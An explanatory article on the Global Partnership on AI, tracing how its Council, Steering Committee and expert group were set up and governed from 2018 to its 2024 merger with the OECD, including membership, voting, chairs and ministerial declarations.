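# The Ministerial Council and governing bodies of the Global Partnership on AI

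## How GPAI was founded and first governed, 2018 to 2021

The Global Partnership on Artificial Intelligence (GPAI, pronounced "gee-pay") is an initiative in which governments and appointed experts work together on the responsible development and use of AI. Fifteen members launched it in June 2020. It now has 46 member countries plus the European Union, according to the OECD's *About the Global Partnership on Artificial Intelligence (GPAI)*. The OECD (Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development), a Paris-based body of 38 mostly wealthy countries, has housed GPAI's secretariat since 2020. In 2019 it adopted a Recommendation on AI, the first intergovernmental standard on the subject, the contents of which are called the OECD AI Principles. GPAI's former website lists five principles for AI itself (inclusive growth and well-being, human-centred values and fairness, transparency, robustness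 and safety, and accountability) and five pieces of advice for governments, such as investing in research and preparing workers for change.

Every GPAI member has to accept the values in these principles, but this is only a political commitment. Under GPAI's revised rules, the *Terms of Reference* (2022), membership creates no binding rights or duties in domestic or international law. GPAI therefore cannot make a government do anything. It can choose subjects, pay for work on them and present the results to ministers, so it matters a good deal who makes those choices.

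### The proposal for an International Panel on AI

The idea for GPAI came from Canada and France, which called for an "international study group" on AI on 7 June 2018, shortly before the G7 summit that Canada was hosting. Under the Government of Canada's *Canada-France Statement on Artificial Intelligence* (2018), the group would consist of government experts and recognised people from science, industry and civil society. A small permanent structure would support it, and it "must be able to work independently". A task force, open to other interested parties, had until the end of 2018 to recommend how to set up the group.

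By December the study group had become the International Panel on Artificial Intelligence, a name that echoes the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change. The mandate that the Prime Minister of Canada published that month kept the mix of experts and officials, and suggested themes ranging from data and privacy to the future of work. It also stated that the panel would produce its reports and assessments at the request of its members. In June the plan had been for the group to decide for itself how to examine the evidence, whereas governments would now commission its work. This didn't strictly contradict the promise of independence, since experts could still answer a commissioned question however they liked.

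In May 2019, after a meeting of G7 digital ministers in Paris, the responsible Canadian and French ministers, Navdeep Bains and Cédric O, published a draft declaration of ten shared values for the panel. At the meeting they had received expressions of interest from Germany, Italy, India, Japan, the United Kingdom, New Zealand and the European Union, according to the Government of Canada's *Canada and France work with international community to support responsible use of artificial intelligence* (2019). Of the other G7 countries, only the United States was not on the list.

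A draft fact sheet from the same project, the French government's *International Panel on Artificial Intelligence*, already describes nearly all the bodies GPAI would later have. A high-level meeting would give strategic direction once a year. A Steering Committee of states, industry, scientists and civil society would meet two or three times a year to oversee the work. An annual assembly of experts would produce a report, and a secretariat would handle administration. Participating countries would also "commit to consider and advance" the panel's conclusions, a mild promise to do something with the experts' work.

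Canada and France had planned to launch the panel at the G7 summit in Biarritz in 2019, but it did not launch until June 2020. According to the French Chamber of Commerce in Singapore's *Launch of the Global Partnership on Artificial Intelligence by 15 Founding Members*, President Emmanuel Macron announced at a forum in Paris in October 2019 that centres of expertise in Paris and Montreal would support the partnership, along with a secretariat at the OECD. Canada and France had therefore decided where the work would happen more than half a year before the United States agreed to take part.

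### The United States joins

For most of this time, the Trump administration was the only G7 government that refused to join. It objected that the Canadian and French approach focused too much on regulation and would hamper American innovation. Michael Kratsios, the White House's chief technology officer, explained why the administration had changed its mind in a May 2020 Associated Press story, carried by Daily Excelsior as *US joins G7 artificial intelligence group to counter China*. He said that a year of negotiation had changed the group's scope, and that the Americans had "worked very hard" to make clear that it would not set standards or make policy.

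The administration's public case for joining was about China. The White House's *Artificial Intelligence Can Serve Democracy* (2020), an extract from an op-ed in *The Wall Street Journal*, says the Chinese Communist Party reportedly used AI to find and punish critics of its handling of the pandemic, and assigned people colour codes that determined who could go out and who had to quarantine. It argues that countries recovering from COVID-19 would have to choose which vision of AI should prevail, and that democracies should shape the technology together while they could. Kratsios also told the Associated Press that Chinese companies were trying to influence international standards on facial recognition and surveillance at the United Nations.

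These two halves of the American position fit together badly, because a partnership that sets no standards, at Washington's own insistence, is an odd remedy if the worry is that Chinese firms are writing them. At most, GPAI could help democracies agree on a position that their diplomats might then take to the bodies that negotiate standards. The concession on scope probably explains the timing better than the argument about China does, because the concession was new in 2020 and China's use of AI for surveillance was already well known. The United States also had a defensive reason to join. Kay Mathiesen, who works on computer ethics at Northeastern University, told the Associated Press that American technology companies operate everywhere and might have to follow whatever rules the rest of the G7 wrote, whether or not the United States joined.

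The 2022 terms kept this limit, confining GPAI to applying AI and putting the OECD principles into practice, not "developing high-level AI norms or policy". They also keep it out of national defence. China was not among the founders, but no published rule excluded it by name. GPAI's *Frequently Asked Questions* (2021) describes membership as open to all countries, with each applicant asked to commit to the OECD's values and show a record of advancing responsible AI "grounded in human rights".

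On 28 May 2020 the G7's science and technology ministers agreed to launch the partnership. Their declaration was mostly about COVID-19 and listed GPAI after shared research data and high-performance computing (G7, 2020). Some newspapers took that as the launch, but the founding members date it to 15 June, when they issued the *Joint statement from founding members of the Global Partnership on Artificial Intelligence* (UK government, 2020). The founders were Canada, France, the other five G7 countries (Germany, Italy, Japan, the United Kingdom and the United States), the European Union, Australia, India, Mexico, New Zealand, Singapore, Slovenia and South Korea. India and Singapore did not belong to the OECD. This was part of the attraction for the OECD, because every new GPAI member would commit to the values in the OECD's principles. The OECD said so openly in *The Global Partnership on AI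 takes off*, a post published on the day of the first meeting.

The founding members launched GPAI while the European Union was still completing its formal accession and the arrangements for the secretariat were in their final stages, according to two footnotes in the copy of the *Joint Statement from founding members of the Global Partnership on Artificial Intelligence* published by Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications (2020). The OECD (2020) expected to settle its role as host "in the coming days". After a six-month extension, the hosting arrangement ran until 30 June 2024, according to a later note by GPAI (2024) on the partnership's future.

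### The first terms of reference

GPAI's founding rules, the 2020 terms of reference, set up three main bodies. Science|Business' *Global artificial intelligence research council launches*, a news report from the month of the launch, lists them as a ruling council that included ministers, a steering committee and a plenary of experts. GPAI's FAQ, which it updated in November 2021 while the first rules still applied, has the fullest description of how these bodies worked.

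The Council, made up of ministers or deputy ministers from every member, was GPAI's highest body. It gave strategic direction and had final authority over all decisions, including who could join.

The Steering Committee turned that direction into work plans and established the working groups. According to Digital Watch's *Global Partnership on Artificial Intelligence*, it also guided the secretariat. Governments held five elected seats on the committee, and people from outside government held six.

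The Multistakeholder Experts Group Plenary was made up of between 100 and 150 experts. They met at least once a year, at the GPAI summit, and elected their own chair by majority vote. For the rest of the year they worked in four groups, on responsible AI, data governance, the future of work, and innovation and commercialisation. The founders had chosen these four themes in the joint statement, before the experts had assembled. After that, the Council and the Steering Committee directed the choice of topics, taking account of what the experts proposed.

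The secretariat at the OECD supported the Council and the Steering Committee, while two centres supported the expert working groups. The International Centre of Expertise in Montreal for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (CEIMIA) supported the groups on responsible AI and data governance. Inria, France's national institute for digital research, supported the other two groups from Paris. The centres were thus in Canada and France, the two countries that had proposed GPAI. The OECD was also a permanent observer in the governing bodies and sent experts to the working groups.

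The procedure for admitting a country illustrates how the bodies shared power. The applicant sent a letter of intent, signed by a minister or ambassador, and confirmed that it endorsed the OECD's values. The Steering Committee, where governments held a minority of the seats, then assessed the applicant's commitment to those values, how active it had been on responsible AI at home and abroad, and the level of AI expertise in its region. The committee made a recommendation to the Council, which decided by a two-thirds majority. Ministers could ignore the recommendation, but they met rarely, and the committee prepared the material they saw.

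Members nominated most experts. From 2021 people could also nominate themselves, with fifteen places open that year. The centres ran the competition for these places, the Steering Committee selected the experts and the Council approved the selection. Experts served for three years as individuals, not as representatives of a country or employer, and were expected to work about six to eight hours a month unpaid. They paid for their own travel unless their government or employer covered it.

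GPAI expected members to fund the secretariat "principally through voluntary financial contributions", and the OECD could also accept staff on loan. Because there was no fixed fee, a member could hold a full seat on the Council while others paid for the secretariat. The 2022 rules addressed this by asking members to contribute equal shares.

GPAI's members had to endorse values and were expected to contribute funds, but nothing in this account obliged them to consider or advance the experts' conclusions. The International Panel's draft fact sheet had included a line about this.

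Later documents mention an Executive Council, in which officials from all members meet between the ministers' yearly sessions. It probably did not exist under that name in these years. GPAI's *General Introduction* (2020), a set of slides from November 2020, shows a single GPAI Council at the top of its organisation chart, and the list of questions and answers from a year later also describes only one. The name appears in the terms that the Council approved in Tokyo in November 2022, under which the Council meets in a ministerial and an executive format. Officials may well have done Council business before then, since the ministers' meetings had to be prepared and ministers are unlikely to have reviewed the files of self-nominated experts themselves. If so, the officials presumably acted as the Council.

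### The request for work on COVID-19

The first priority GPAI acted on was COVID-19, which it received before its governing bodies were operating. The G7 science ministers included the pandemic in the partnership's initial focus in their declaration of 28 May 2020. On 15 June, the fifteen founders repeated the request, asking the experts to investigate in the short term how AI could help countries respond to the pandemic and recover from it. The Council, which was responsible for giving direction, did not meet until December.

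According to the OECD's *An introduction to the Global Partnership on AI's Pandemic Response*, a "GPAI Task Force" invited the working group on responsible AI to form a special subgroup. The task force does not appear in GPAI's organisation chart from November 2020. It may have descended from the one that Canada and France set up in 2018, but the documents don't settle this. A later report by the subgroup says the request came from GPAI's members. Either way, governments chose the subject and most of the subgroup's members. GPAI's *AI & Pandemic Response Sub-Working Group Report* (2020) says that sixteen countries and international bodies designated the members. Of the 21 members at the end of November, 15 were men, 6 were women, and 13 came from universities.

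The experts were fairly free to decide what to do about the subject. At their first meeting, on 20 August, they discussed what their mandate should be and settled on a first project, a catalogue of AI tools for fighting the pandemic, with recommendations. They put the work out to tender in September and got five bids. On 5 October, a committee of eight volunteers from the subgroup (separate from GPAI's Steering Committee) picked The Future Society, a non-profit that works on AI policy. The final report was due seven weeks later.

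For GPAI's report *Responsible AI in pandemic response*, The Future Society's team found 93 initiatives, of which 65 were AI tools and applications and 19 were platforms for speeding up research or pooling effort. The rest were ethical frameworks and one governance mechanism. The team used desk research to score the 84 tools and platforms on their relevance to pandemics and on how available, widely adopted and feasible they were. It kept the 30 with the highest scores and added six to cover kinds of work missing from the top 30. It then studied these 36 further through surveys and interviews with project leaders.

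The obstacles that came up had little to do with algorithms. Developers complained of slow procedures for complying with data protection law, of small and unrepresentative datasets, and of a public that did not trust them. COVI, a Canadian contact-tracing app that used AI and collected more sensitive data than most, had run into exactly that distrust. The team made four main recommendations:

- help to shape a global framework for governing health data;
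- support a central portal for pandemic research;
- address gaps such as the public's reluctance to accept AI tools and vaccines;
- set up small task forces drawn from all the working groups.

The subgroup's members then rated the recommendations and their 17 sub-points from one to five in an online survey that lasted about two days, and 13 of the 21 had answered by 27 November. Their answers produced three priorities for the next months: working on the health data framework, educating the public about tools such as contact-tracing apps, and finding ways to directly support projects that could bring quick relief. This part of GPAI therefore set its agenda without any minister taking part, and such a small, short survey is a thin basis for a programme.

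A year later, the subgroup had turned these priorities into two projects, which it described in GPAI's *AI and Pandemic Response Working Group* (2021). Alice Oh, a computer scientist at the Korea Advanced Institute of Science and Technology, and Yoshua Bengio, the Canadian AI researcher, jointly led one of them, a roadmap for using AI to discover drugs in the public domain. The roadmap recommended that governments fund open academic research on diseases that companies neglect, create procurement programmes to turn academic prototypes into finished drugs, and set up or adopt a permanent non-profit organisation to coordinate the work. This was policy advice, which GPAI could evidently give even though the Americans had kept it from making policy.

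The other project reused the catalogue. The Future Society classified 66 AI systems, and the subgroup's committee narrowed them to 26, then chose 11 of those as possible partners. They included systems for detecting COVID-19 in chest scans and for modelling how mask-wearing affects its spread. The committee planned to interview projects in 2022 and choose one to three to help.

The founders got the investigation they had asked for, but it was slow to provide help in an emergency. Seventeen months after the request, the project with "immediate response" in its title was still choosing whom to support. The subgroup's co-chairs, Oh and the Belgian imaging researcher Paul Suetens, wrote that AI had fallen far short of its potential in the pandemic. Both yearly reports open with a notice that they contain the personal opinions of experts and not necessarily the views of GPAI or its members, so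 the governments that had requested the work did not have to endorse its findings.

### The Montreal and Paris summits

The Council held its first meeting online on 4 December 2020, as part of a summit that Canada hosted from Montreal. Canada held the chair for 2020 and 2021. Prime Minister Justin Trudeau and President Macron opened the meeting. Darpan Magazine's *PM warns of dangers of unchecked AI* (2020) reports that Trudeau said AI could help fight disease and climate change but could also create new problems "if left unchecked".

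The meeting's recorded outcomes concern who could take part. Brazil, the Netherlands, Poland and Spain were to join after the meeting. UNESCO, the United Nations agency for education, science and culture, became an observer in both the Council and the Steering Committee. Until then, the OECD had been the only international organisation with that status. *UNESCO joins Global Partnership on Artificial Intelligence as observer*, India Education Diary's reprint of UNESCO's own announcement, reports that the agency's representative, Gabriela Ramos, offered to help find members in Africa and urged GPAI to align its work with the recommendation on AI ethics that UNESCO was then drafting.

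The experts held their first plenary at the same summit. The pandemic subgroup presented its findings there, and CSER's *GPAI AI and Pandemic Response report and video* (2020) includes a recording of one discussion. Joanna Shields, a subgroup member from the drug-discovery company BenevolentAI, was pleased with how quickly the groups had started work. In *Global Partnership on Artificial Intelligence Montreal Summit*, Shields (2020) also wanted the membership to reflect society and every expert to be heard. The subgroup's own report asked for more women and for more members from the Global South.

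France hosted the second summit in Paris on 11 and 12 November 2021 and took over as Lead Chair of the Council for the year ahead. GPAI had 25 members by then. The OECD's *The Global Partnership on AI (GPAI)* highlights that the chair of the experts' plenary presented the experts' report to Macron.

The ministers don't seem to have issued a declaration at either meeting. The OECD's list of Council declarations starts in November 2022, but this is weak evidence on its own because the list belongs to the later, merged organisation and might leave out older texts. The accounts from UNESCO and the OECD don't mention a declaration either, and both organisations had reason to. The two summits produced a handful of membership decisions, some speeches by heads of government, and reports by the experts. The only joint political text from these years is the founding statement of June 2020, which the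 members issued before the Council first met.

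## Who decided what under the rules of November 2022

The Council approved revised terms of reference at GPAI's third summit, in Tokyo on 22 November 2022. These replaced the founding rules and governed the partnership until it merged with the OECD's AI work in July 2024. The Council kept its final authority but from then on met in two formats. Ministers or their deputies met once a year as the Ministerial Council. Officials from the same members met at least three times a year as the Executive Council, which took over most decisions.

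### Ministers, officials and the Steering Committee

Under GPAI's revised terms, ministers admitted and expelled members, approved the themes that experts would work on, and approved new support centres and any change to the terms. They could also issue public statements or recommendations that drew on the experts' work. The Executive Council made most other decisions. It appointed the experts, set up and closed working groups, approved every project and the budget, and directed the secretariat and the centres. It also handled applications for membership and proposals for themes before ministers voted on them. Ministers met once a year and could not easily rewrite a proposal at the meeting, so the officials on the council probably had a good deal of influence over ministers' decisions too.

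The Steering Committee lost the most authority. It could still propose working groups and give its views on countries that wanted to join, but it could no longer establish the groups or assess the applicants. It still assembled the Work Plan (the yearly list of projects), recommended which experts to appoint and assigned them to groups. Governments gained a sixth seat on the committee, matching the experts' six. A contested decision needed two-thirds of the votes, or eight out of twelve, so each side needed at least two votes from the other to pass one.

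Three of the government seats belonged to the three members that led the Council. The Executive Council filled the others, one of which it had to give to an emerging or developing country. That reserved seat was apparently empty by the end, since a concept note of June 2024 lists only five governments on the committee: India, Japan, Serbia, the United Kingdom and the United States (GPAI, 2024). India, Japan and Serbia held seats as chairs, and neither the United Kingdom nor the United States could have taken the reserved seat. Under the terms, a seat stayed vacant if too few members put themselves forward.

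The secretariat at the OECD had to keep out of the "technical or substantive aspects" of the experts' work. The centres in Montreal and Paris, which supported that work, were renamed Expert Support Centres.

### From a theme to a project

A subject had to pass through seven steps before GPAI's experts could start work on it:

1. The Multistakeholder Expert Group, the assembly of all the experts, proposed themes for the following year.
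2. The Incoming Support Chair, the member due to lead the Council next, used these to draft a proposal and consulted the other two chairs.
3. The Executive Council discussed the draft and submitted a final version to ministers.
4. The Ministerial Council approved the themes.
5. The expert working groups proposed projects.
6. The Steering Committee assembled the projects into a Work Plan and consulted the group concerned about any changes.
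7. The Executive Council approved the Work Plan.

The experts had the first word, but governments alone controlled four of the seven steps.

Projects didn't always follow this order. The working group on innovation and commercialisation began a project on AI for small farms in 2022, when farming was not one of GPAI's themes. The experts' annual report for that year, published by GPAI, describes a growing library of success stories, AI suppliers and public farm data. The group planned to launch a first version of a web portal for farmers in December 2023. GPAI's *Multistakeholder Expert Group Annual Report* (2023) lists the project under two existing priorities, resilient society and climate change. Ministers then adopted sustainable agriculture as a new theme in New Delhi on 13 December 2023, according to GPAI's *2023 Ministerial Declaration* (2023). India was responsible for drafting the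 themes as that year's Incoming Support Chair.

Another project started with a request from one member. In their 2022 report, the experts had named foundation models, the large general-purpose systems behind chatbots, as a subject to explore. OpenAI released ChatGPT eight days after the Tokyo meeting, and the American members asked the experts' new chair, the technology adviser Inma Martinez, for a quick analysis of generative AI. Martinez called together the centres and the heads of the working groups in January 2023, and they held a town hall for experts and governments on 15 May. These discussions led to a proposal called SAFE (Safety and Assurance of Generative AI), the first project to span all the working groups. In November 2023 the experts were still waiting for the Council to approve it at the New Delhi summit.

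So a request that members considered urgent took most of a year to become a project. Martinez wrote that the experts could react only because their chair had a direct relationship with one of the members, which was an admission that the official route was too slow and that a government with the right contact could get around it. By the end of 2023, the Steering Committee and the Executive Council had agreed on a faster procedure for approving projects.

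The members' priorities also became more prominent in the experts' planning. In 2022 the experts organised their plans under four headings of their own, such as participatory governance and wider access to the economic benefits of AI. A year later they used four priorities that members had identified: resilient society, climate change, human rights and global health. Resilient society was the theme Japan had chosen for its year as Lead Chair. But when members and experts met in Montreal in September 2023 to design new projects together, the organisers cancelled the session on climate change because too few people wanted to attend.

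### Who paid for the work

Contributions remained voluntary, but under the revised terms members were expected to fund the secretariat in equal shares and commit the money before the year began. The Executive Council could grant exceptions. By 2024 each member's share was €54,000, according to GPAI's concept note. If all 29 members had paid, the total would have been about €1.57 million a year.

Members funded the secretariat in equal shares, but not the research. The countries that hosted the centres paid for them, and Canada and France provided the basic yearly budget for projects. The Work Plan for 2024 contained 25 projects, 12 of them new, and the experts reported that the new ones needed more money than this budget offered. They invited members to "adopt" projects, including five ideas from the Montreal workshop, such as coordinating access to computing power and auditing whether AI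 developers follow safety codes. A government willing to pay could therefore influence which ideas were carried out, whatever the formal voting rules.

### Who answered for the reports

Governments chose the subjects, but the experts alone were responsible for what they wrote. At least three experts led each project, and all of its leaders had to approve the finished report. The report had to name every expert who had approved it. Officials and the Steering Committee received drafts and could comment, but the rules gave no government body the power to approve the text. At the 2022 IGF, the United Nations' yearly forum on internet governance, GPAI repeated that the experts were responsible for the projects.

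A committee of experts also wrote the annual report, which summarised the year's projects and proposed the next themes. The committee included the experts' chair, the other experts on the Steering Committee and the heads of the working groups. The report then went to the ministers, who had to welcome and discuss it but did not have to accept any of it.

The 2022 report made twelve recommendations to governments, ten of which asked them to "consider" something. One was to consider the merits of either a formal framework for regulating AI or guidelines for industry, a request that almost any government would meet. The two firmer recommendations were to launch prize competitions for responsible AI and to develop tools for checking how AI affects the UN's development goals. In their Tokyo declaration (GPAI, 2022), the ministers welcomed the report and took note of the recommendations. Joanna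 Shields, who was stepping down as the experts' chair, had asked for more in the report's foreword: "We need to trust them, listen to them". The arrangement gave the experts plenty of freedom to write, but it also let ministers praise a report without acting on it.

### Voting

Members voted on a proposal only if at least one of them objected to it, and it then normally needed a two-thirds majority to pass. They could also decide between meetings by written procedure, which gave them two weeks to object. The Lead Chair could shorten this period after consulting the other two chairs.

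GPAI had 29 members after the Tokyo meeting. If all of them voted, a two-thirds majority required 20 votes, so ten members could block a decision. Electing a new Incoming Support Chair required a simple majority, or 15 votes.

The number of members also limited the number of experts. GPAI could have up to six experts per member, or 174 in all. Each member could nominate three, so governments could nominate up to 87, half of a full expert group, but the officials on the Executive Council appointed all the experts. In 2023 there were 150 experts. Scientists made up 56% of them and trade unionists 2%, or about three people, although trade unions had one of the six expert seats on the Steering Committee.

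A single government could block outside support for a project, whereas expelling a member took 20 governments. If a company or another outside body planned to provide money or other significant support through a centre, the centre had to inform the Executive Council and the Steering Committee in advance. The collaboration could not go ahead if any member objected.

### Joining and leaving

Officials now assessed applicants, but the three criteria were largely unchanged from the first rules. In GPAI's *Membership and Observers* (2021), the Steering Committee had worked out how to apply them, suggesting eleven sources of data, including Freedom House's scores for political freedom, the Economist Intelligence Unit's democracy index and an index of AI surveillance. Applicants also had to describe their laws on digital surveillance and online content restrictions. There was no pass mark, but a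 country like China would have done badly on several of these measures.

Ministers still made the final decision on new members. The partnership grew from 15 members in June 2020 to 19 after the first summit. Belgium, the Czech Republic, Denmark, Ireland, Israel and Sweden had joined by November 2021, bringing the total to 25. Argentina, Senegal, Serbia and Türkiye joined in Tokyo, bringing it to 29. Senegal was the only African member, although officials were to seek out applicants from under-represented regions under the revised terms.

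The terms also let GPAI review whether a member upheld the shared values. Either the Executive Council or the Steering Committee could open a review by simple majority. On the Steering Committee this meant seven votes, so the six experts and one government could have put another government under review. The member could submit information for a written report, after which ministers could end its membership by a two-thirds majority. A removed member could apply again later. Neither the Tokyo declaration nor the New Delhi declaration a year later mentions a review.

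The European Union was the only member that was not a country. The 2022 terms treated it like any other member, with one vote, and twelve of its member states had their own seats. If all twelve had voted with the Union, they would have had 13 votes together, enough to block a two-thirds decision but two short of electing a chair. Since the merger, according to the OECD, the Union has taken part under Supplementary Protocol No. 1 to the OECD's founding convention. It can still chair meetings and sit on the body that prepares decisions, so its practical position seems to have changed less than its legal one.

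### The three chairs

Three members led the Council at any time. Each served three years in a row, as Incoming Support Chair, Lead Chair and then Outgoing Support Chair. The Lead Chair ran the meetings and represented the members in public. Because the Incoming Support Chair drafted the themes for the following year, a country could influence the agenda before it became Lead Chair.

News reports and official announcements often blur these roles. Japan was next in line after France, but ETV Bharat described the Tokyo meeting as India's symbolic takeover from France. India had been elected Incoming Support Chair, with more than two-thirds of first-preference votes. Canada and the United States came next and received the two remaining government seats on the Steering Committee, which still had five such seats.

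Under the terms, the Lead Chair was expected to host the summit unless members agreed otherwise, but from 2021 to 2024 the member about to become Lead Chair hosted the year-end summit. India, for example, hosted the December 2023 summit while Japan was still Lead Chair.

The 2024 records conflict on Serbia's role. In their July declaration, the ministers called Serbia Lead Chair "for 2024-25" (GPAI, 2024). In their Belgrade declaration that December, they named India as Lead Chair for 2024 and Serbia as a co-chair for 2025 (GPAI, 2024). The December version is probably right, because it matches CADE's *Serbia to chair Global Partnership on Artificial Intelligence (GPAI)*, which has India leading in 2024, with Japan outgoing and Serbia incoming.

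The merger then ended the rotation. Serbia had expected to spend three years among the chairs, according to the Government of Serbia's *Serbia will chair GPAI for next three years*. Instead, it shared the chair with Slovakia in 2025, as the Council's meeting record shows (GPAI, 2025). India lost the year it would have had as Outgoing Support Chair. Slovakia planned to host a summit in November 2025, according to the Council of the European Union's *AOB for the meeting of the Transport, Telecommunications and Energy Council* (2025). Digital Today reported that South Korea and Singapore are the co-chairs for 2026. They chaired the February meeting in New Delhi, which India hosted, according to their summary (GPAI, 2026).

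| Year | Lead Chair or co-chairs | Support Chairs | Ministers' meetings (host) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | Canada | Not recorded | Online, 4 December (Canada) |
| 2021 | Canada | France (incoming) | Paris, 11–12 November (France) |
| 2022 | France | Canada (outgoing), Japan (incoming) | Tokyo, 21–22 November (Japan) |
| 2023 | Japan | France (outgoing), India (incoming) | New Delhi, 13 December (India) |
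| 2024 | India | Japan (outgoing), Serbia (incoming) | New Delhi, 3–4 July (India); Belgrade, 4 December (Serbia) |
| 2025 | Serbia and Slovakia | None after the merger | Bratislava, planned for 25–26 November (Slovakia) |
| 2026 | Singapore and South Korea | None after the merger | New Delhi, 20 February (India) |

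## From the Tokyo declaration to the merger with the OECD, 2022 to 2024

GPAI's ministers issued three joint declarations between November 2022 and July 2024. In December 2023 they promised to strengthen GPAI's independence, and less than seven months later they announced that it would merge with the OECD's work on AI. Officials had settled on the merger before the announcement, after talks on renewing the secretariat's hosting agreement failed.

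### The Tokyo declaration

The ministers adopted the Tokyo declaration on 22 November 2022, the same day they approved the revised rules. Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications describes the declaration as the first by ministers at a GPAI summit (*Results of GPAI Summit 2022*, 2022), so the Montreal and Paris summits probably ended without one.

In the text GPAI published, ministers reaffirmed the OECD AI Principles and opposed "unlawful and irresponsible use" of AI. They supported Japan's plan to promote a resilient society by using AI and empowering citizens. They did not mention generative AI or advanced systems; ChatGPT had not yet been released.

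The ministers mainly asked for money. They welcomed further contributions from members to the secretariat and to a proposed pooled fund for projects, but set no amount or deadline. A year later Canada and France were still providing the basic project budget, so the appeal seems to have achieved little. The ministers also encouraged members to work closely with the experts and invited other countries to help promote GPAI's values.

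Ministers noted that the OECD had created a Working Party on AI Governance, made up of government officials, and described it as a complement to GPAI's projects. GPAI merged with the working party twenty months later.

### What the G7 asked of GPAI in 2023

At their summit in Hiroshima on 20 May 2023, the G7 leaders told their ministers to set up the Hiroshima AI Process, a series of discussions on generative AI. A G7 working group would run it "in cooperation with the OECD and GPAI", according to the extract in *Results of the G7 Digital and Tech Ministers' Meeting* (2023) by Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications.

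By September the ministers had divided the work into four parts, which they listed in a G7 statement. The OECD would report on the risks and opportunities of generative AI. The G7 itself would draw up guiding principles and a code of conduct for companies developing advanced systems. The fourth part, "project-based cooperation", would involve GPAI. In a statement on 30 October, the leaders told ministers to finish the whole framework by the end of the year, again in cooperation with GPAI and the OECD (G7, 2023).

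In the finished framework, published on 1 December, the G7 (2023) asked GPAI to work with the OECD and UNESCO on the Global Challenge on Trust in the Age of Generative AI, an initiative to test ideas for countering disinformation. It also asked GPAI to carry out projects on generative AI that would help put the Hiroshima principles and code into practice. The ministers named the OECD as the body to consult on how to check whether companies followed the code, along with unnamed "other stakeholders".

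Although every G7 country belonged to GPAI, it played only a minor role in that year's most prominent international work on AI. That work consisted largely of writing norms, which GPAI's own rules kept it from developing.

### The third centre, in Tokyo

The Hiroshima process gave GPAI a third Expert Support Centre. Japan proposed it at the Ministerial Council in New Delhi in December 2023, and the Council approved it. The centre opened on 1 July 2024 inside the National Institute of Information and Communications Technology, a Japanese public research institute, according to the GPAI Tokyo Expert Support Center's *GPAI Tokyo Innovation Workshop 2025* (2025). Its purpose was to support research in line with the Hiroshima principles and code, and projects that would give governments evidence for their generative AI policies.

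Under GPAI's rules, only its ministers could approve a new centre. Yet on 1 December, twelve days before the GPAI ministers met, the G7 ministers welcomed projects by the "forthcoming GPAI Tokyo Center". Japan chaired both the G7 and GPAI that year and had evidently secured the support of the other G7 governments in advance. Japan would also pay for the centre, so it would cost the other members little.

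### The New Delhi declaration of December 2023

Jain (2023) reported in *GPAI adopts New Delhi declaration on artificial intelligence* that all 29 members agreed to the next declaration on 13 December 2023, after a four-hour discussion between India and other members, including the United Kingdom, France and Japan.

The two priorities of India, the incoming Lead Chair, were the new theme of sustainable agriculture and fairer access to the computing power, good datasets, algorithms, software and testing facilities that AI research needs. Ministers supported India's intention to back projects on fairer access, as long as they complied with intellectual property and data protection law. No member promised any computing power or data of its own.

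This time the ministers discussed advanced AI. In GPAI's text they recognised how quickly it was improving and listed their concerns, including disinformation, unemployment, a lack of transparency and threats to human rights and democratic values. They saw GPAI's role as running applied projects, including some on generative AI. Six weeks earlier, many of the same governments had signed the Bletchley Declaration at the United Kingdom's AI Safety Summit, which warned of "serious, even catastrophic, harm" from the most capable systems (Natorski 2025, *Multilateralism in the Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence*). In New Delhi ministers acknowledged the Bletchley text but did not include catastrophic harm in their own list. They added risks to safety and security and the malicious use of AI only in July 2024.

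The commitments were again mild. Members would "adopt" experts' projects that suited their priorities, publicise GPAI's results, and work in their own countries towards safe and trustworthy AI, using regulation or standards where they thought these appropriate. They also wanted more low- and middle-income countries to join. GPAI had 29 members on 31 March 2024, according to CEIMIA's *Activity Report* (2025), the same number as after the Tokyo summit.

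Ministers committed to strengthening GPAI's "independent and unique identity" and to making it a "nodal initiative" in global cooperation on AI. They also supported working more closely with other organisations, including the OECD, to "avoid duplication of efforts".

### How the members decided to merge

When ministers made this promise, the memorandum of understanding under which the OECD hosted GPAI's secretariat was about to expire. The memorandum, signed by Canada, France and the OECD, ran until December 2023. Members spent part of that year trying to negotiate a replacement but failed. GPAI's concept note of June 2024, the main record of what followed, does not explain why. Members then supported a six-month extension, to 30 June 2024, to give themselves time to agree on a lasting arrangement. The New Delhi declaration does not mention the expiring memorandum, the failed negotiations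 or the extension.

At the same summit, ministers and officials welcomed the chair's proposal for a small working group on GPAI's future. Eighteen of the 29 members joined it at first. The group discussed what GPAI was for, what it should produce and how to govern it, and came up with two options. GPAI could keep its structure and move its secretariat out of the OECD, or it could form a joint body with the OECD under the GPAI name.

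| Date in 2024 | Step |
|---|---|
| January to May | The working group met five times |
| 7 March | The group presented its two options, and the Executive Council chose the joint body |
| 4 June | The Executive Council approved a detailed proposal, on condition that the secretariat clarified the role of the support centres |
| 7 June | The secretariat posted a revised text; one member then asked for further changes |
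| 26 June | The Executive Council approved the final text and sent it to ministers |
| 28 June | Deadline for ministers to comment, with silence counting as approval |
| 30 June | The extended hosting arrangement expired |
| 3 July | The Ministerial Council met in New Delhi |

Ministers had two days, instead of the usual two weeks, to object to the largest change in GPAI's history. In practice, officials had made the decision on 7 March. By late June, a minister who disliked it had little choice but to accept it, because rejecting the text would have left GPAI without a host within days. Even in March, the alternative was to find a new host for the secretariat, and presumably a legal basis and money for it, in less than four months.

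The secretariat drafted the proposal at the members' request. Its staff worked at the OECD, so one side of the merger wrote the terms, although the members had already chosen the option and they reviewed each version. Members had a financial reason to agree. After the merger, the secretariat would rely mainly on the OECD's core budget, and members that did not pay into that budget would pay €20,000 a year instead of €54,000.

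Jitin Prasada, India's minister of state for electronics and information technology, chaired the Ministerial Council's meeting on 3 July, which was held partly online. *6th meeting of the GPAI Ministerial Council held on 3rd July 2024* (2024), from India's Ministry of Electronics & IT, attributes the agreement to "extensive discussions and deliberations" and presents it as proof of India's leadership. But if no minister had objected by 28 June, the ministers had already approved the merger, and the meeting served to announce it.

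### What became of the promise of independence

In their July 2024 declaration, published by GPAI, ministers recalled their December promise, slightly reworded as a "unique and independent identity". They also announced an integrated partnership with the OECD, without explaining how GPAI could be both independent and integrated. They promised that GPAI would keep its name and that all members would take part equally, whether or not they belonged to the OECD. Members would decide on admissions and priorities by consensus, and could agree on their own working methods.

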